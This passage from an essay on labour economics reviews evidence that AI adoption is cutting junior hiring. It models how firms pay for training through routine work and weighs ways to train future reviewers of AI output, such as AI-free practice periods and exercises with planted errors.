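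Timing raises another doubt. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses the LinkedIn profiles of about 10.6 million people. Those who graduated from 2022 onwards took longer to find jobs in highly exposed occupations, but the delays began months before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that trends diverged before its release, particularly around the pandemic. They reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline took them below it. Both findings can be right if an earlier slump was followed by an effect of AI.

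In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) examine AI's effect more directly by comparing firms that adopted it with firms that did not. They use CVs and job advertisements covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. A firm counts as an adopter if it has advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, accounting for under 4 per cent of the firms but about 16 per cent of the jobs.

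Junior employment followed parallel trends at adopters and non-adopters from 2015 to 2022. It then fell by about 9 per cent at adopters, relative to non-adopters, within six quarters. Senior employment showed no such break. The fall was larger in occupations more exposed to AI, and adopters also dropped more of the exposed tasks from their advertisements for juniors. The change in advertisements supports the claim that AI is taking over work juniors used to do, and that adopters are not just cutting costs.

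Firms chose whether to adopt AI, however, and adopters are much larger than other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger allow for shocks to each industry and find no sign that adopters' junior jobs react differently to interest rates, but an unmeasured difference between the groups could still bias the estimate. The study's definition of an adopter also misses firms whose staff use AI without any official project, which probably makes the estimate too small.

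| Source | Comparison | Result | What it can attribute to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young workers in more and less exposed jobs | 19% gap by June 2026 | A pattern that fits AI, with other causes possible |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Firms that did and did not advertise for AI staff | Junior jobs down about 9% at adopters | An effect of adoption, if nothing else set adopters apart after 2022 |
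| *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* | Graduates of different years | Longer searches for exposed jobs, starting before ChatGPT | Nothing directly, but it rules out ChatGPT as the cause of the earliest delays |

Evidence from other countries is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment, and a British study that found firms highly exposed to AI had slowed hiring, particularly of juniors. ProMarket reports that exposed employers in Sweden cut their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds, while the change in departures was about a quarter as large. Swedish rules protect existing staff, so one would expect employers there to adjust through hiring whatever the cause. American employers can dismiss people much more freely, yet they also adjusted mainly through hiring.

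The American decline started early in 2023, sooner than firms could have automated much junior work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest, but cannot test, that some firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If those firms were too optimistic about AI, hiring may recover. But the firms would still lack the people they did not recruit in the meantime, and could make up the shortage only by hiring from competitors.

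### Promotion and the future supply of reviewers

The supply of reviewers depends on how many juniors become seniors, but there is much less data on promotion than on hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that promotion rates for juniors rose slightly at firms that adopted AI, and that fewer juniors left. The rise in promotion rates was statistically significant but small compared with the fall in hiring.

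The rise in the promotion rate looks mildly encouraging, since a small rise could offset much of the decline in juniors. A firm with 100 juniors that promotes 10 per cent of them a year gains ten seniors. With 91 juniors, it would need to promote 11 per cent to gain as many. But the rate may have risen without any change in how firms promote. When a firm hires fewer beginners, its remaining juniors have been there longer on average, so a larger share of them are due for promotion. A promotion also shows only that the firm needed a senior, not that the person promoted can find errors.

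Firms that hire many more juniors than they promote also have some slack, because most juniors leave long before they would review anyone's work. Suppose a consultancy hires 100 graduates and 15 of them eventually become managers. If it hired only 80, it could still have 15 managers by keeping 19 per cent of them rather than 15 per cent, though it would have fewer people to choose from and would have to persuade a larger share to stay. A fall in junior hiring of the size in these studies therefore need not cause a shortage of reviewers, if those who remain still get enough practice. Poorer learning would be harder to offset, because it affects everyone the firm promotes.

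None of these datasets shows what work juniors did or how well they could later review it. Neither the American payroll data nor the CV data shows a fall in senior employment, though even if the argument is right, one would not expect a fall yet. A graduate whom a firm did not hire in 2023 might have been reviewing other people's work by 2026, but would not have become a partner until well into the 2030s.

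### Paying for training with routine work

Firms have a reason to underinvest in training even without AI. Gary Becker pointed out that a firm that pays to teach general skills may lose the trained employee to a rival. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano explains how entry-level work can cover the cost of training. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which pays for the training before the associate leaves. If AI can review the contract for almost nothing, clients will stop paying those rates.

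Garicano and Rayo (2025) model this exchange in *Training in the Age of AI*. The junior has no money and cannot credibly promise to pay later, so can only offer work in return. The senior therefore spreads the training out to get as much work from the junior as possible. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes AI as raising both the floor and the ceiling in this exchange. The floor is what a junior must be able to do to be worth more than AI. The ceiling is what a fully trained person can produce with AI's help.

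The result depends on Garicano and Rayo's expertise leverage ratio. In the current version of *Training in the Age of AI*, this is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant *e* (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI.

A simplified version of the model shows where *e* comes from. Let *Y* be the yearly output of a fully trained person and *r* the rate at which everyone discounts the future. A junior can leave at any time and earn whatever their knowledge will produce. They will stay for *s* more years of unpaid training only if earning the full *Y* afterwards is worth at least as much as leaving now. With *s* years to go, the firm can therefore teach them enough to produce at most *Y*e^(−*rs*) a year. If the firm keeps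 this output, a training period of *T* years is worth *TY*e^(−*rT*) to it at the start. This value is highest when *T* equals 1/*r*, in which case the junior begins with just enough knowledge to produce *Y*/*e* a year.

Suppose that AI can produce up to *A* a year for almost nothing. If *Y*/*A* is above *e*, the junior's starting output was already higher than *A*, and the schedule does not change. If it is below *e*, the early part of the schedule becomes worthless, so the firm has to teach the junior enough to produce *A* on the first day, and training lasts only ln(*Y*/*A*)/*r* years. The table uses invented figures and a discount rate of 20 per cent a year.

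| Output of a trained person | Output AI can match | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $100,000 | 3.0 | 5.0 years | $552,000 |
| $300,000 | $200,000 | 1.5 | 2.0 years | $405,000 |
| $300,000 | $250,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 years | $228,000 |
| $600,000 | $300,000 | 2.0 | 3.5 years | $1,040,000 |

In the first row, the value is the same as it would be without AI. As AI improves in the next two rows, juniors catch up with it sooner, have less left to learn, and work for the firm for a shorter time. If recruiting and supervising a junior costs $300,000, the firm in the third row will not hire any. In the last row, AI also doubles what a trained person can do, so training is worth more than in any other row even though the ratio is below *e*. A low ratio therefore removes the guarantee, but a firm may still train juniors.

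Nobody has estimated the ratio for auditors or lawyers. To estimate it, a firm would have to know what a fully trained person produces with AI and what AI produces alone. Much of a reviewer's work is catching errors before they reach a client, and if the firm does not count those errors, it will underestimate what a trained reviewer is worth and hire too few juniors.

In Garicano and Rayo's model, juniors do routine work in exchange for training, but could learn just as much without doing it. The Missing Junior Loop treats the same work as practice, so a junior who skips it does not learn. Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) includes both ideas. Novices learn an expert's unwritten methods only by working alongside the expert, and they provide labour in return. Ide assumes that a novice who does this always acquires the mentor's full skill, which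 is optimistic.

The difference matters when a firm looks for a remedy. A government grant could replace the lost payment, but the junior might still spend the year forwarding AI drafts. If the firm used a good simulator to replace the practice, it would have to pay for juniors' hours that it could not bill to a client.

### Proposals for training reviewers

Some proposals deal with payment. Kellogg Insight mentions contracts that bind juniors to lower pay for longer after their training, and government grants or loans, and notes that both are costly. Rayo prefers changes to education. If universities taught more general principles, graduates could start work able to do more than AI alone. That would help with the floor in his model, but universities would have to teach some of the judgment that people have so far learned at work.

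Other proposals make review the entry-level job. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines a call-centre career that starts with handling calls, then moves to escalated cases, quality evaluation, designing AI conversations and finally supervising operations. Juniors would practise mainly on AI's output instead of on customers' calls. The paper leaves open whether firms will invest in such careers or hire fewer people and hope to find seniors elsewhere.

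Two findings are reasons for caution about having people review from their first day, even though reviewing is the job they will eventually do. In Carrasco's study, participants who had only reviewed found fewer mechanical errors. In Shen and Tamkin's study, people who left debugging to AI scored lowest on the quiz. A junior who corrects AI drafts with AI's help could also learn less. A senior might prevent this by asking the junior to explain each correction. *Coaching Today's Auditors* suggests a simple way to encourage such supervision, which is to schedule the same preparers and reviewers together the following year and tell them early.

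A firm could also build exercises from its own past errors. It would save drafts in which reviewers or clients found mistakes, remove the corrections, and have juniors look for the mistakes. Juniors would get quick feedback and see rare errors more often than in ordinary work. The collection would lack errors that nobody had found, so experts would have to redo a sample of old work to find some. Researchers have often used planted errors to test auditors, nurses and AI systems, but testing people once does not show whether they would improve with repeated exercises.

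Catalini and colleagues have more confidence in AI-generated practice, which they expect to shorten the time people take to master a skill. AI could produce unlimited flawed workpapers at almost no cost. But someone would need to check that the flaws were realistic, and an AI model is unlikely to insert errors that it cannot detect.

*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a study of software engineering, proposes protected spaces in which juniors do small tasks chosen for what they teach, then larger tasks in which they define the problem themselves. It also suggests that employers judge juniors more on whether they notice gaps in their own knowledge when they use AI. It cites nuclear power as a precedent, because US rules require licensed operators to train regularly on simulators for emergencies they seldom meet in automated plants. But simulators help those operators keep skills they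 already have, whereas a new auditor still has to acquire them.

The simplest protected space is a period of work without AI. Shen and Tamkin's experiment comes closest to testing this, and the group without AI did better on the quiz. They were only slightly slower on average, although four of the 26 didn't finish the second task, which everyone with AI finished. The pilot studies also showed that such a rule is hard to enforce. In the first, 35 per cent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25 per cent did so despite stricter warnings. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another platform and recording participants' screens. A firm might have to hold its AI-free work in a supervised room, as the programming contests do.

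Some organisations have begun to see sustaining staff skills as part of managing AI. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior software practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* and made the sustainability of staff skills one of eight dimensions on which a company should assess itself. This gives managers a reason to check whether their staff are keeping their skills, but it does not show which kind of training works.

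Nobody has yet tested whether any of these methods helps people catch more errors in AI drafts a year or two later. A large audit firm could do so with a single intake of graduates, randomly assigning half to prepare their first few dozen workpapers by hand and half to review AI drafts of the same workpapers, with equal coaching for both. After a year, everyone would review an unfamiliar file containing planted errors, including some omissions. The firm would need to keep the two groups apart and accept slower work from one of them, but these are small drawbacks compared with discovering in the 2030s that its new managers cannot review.
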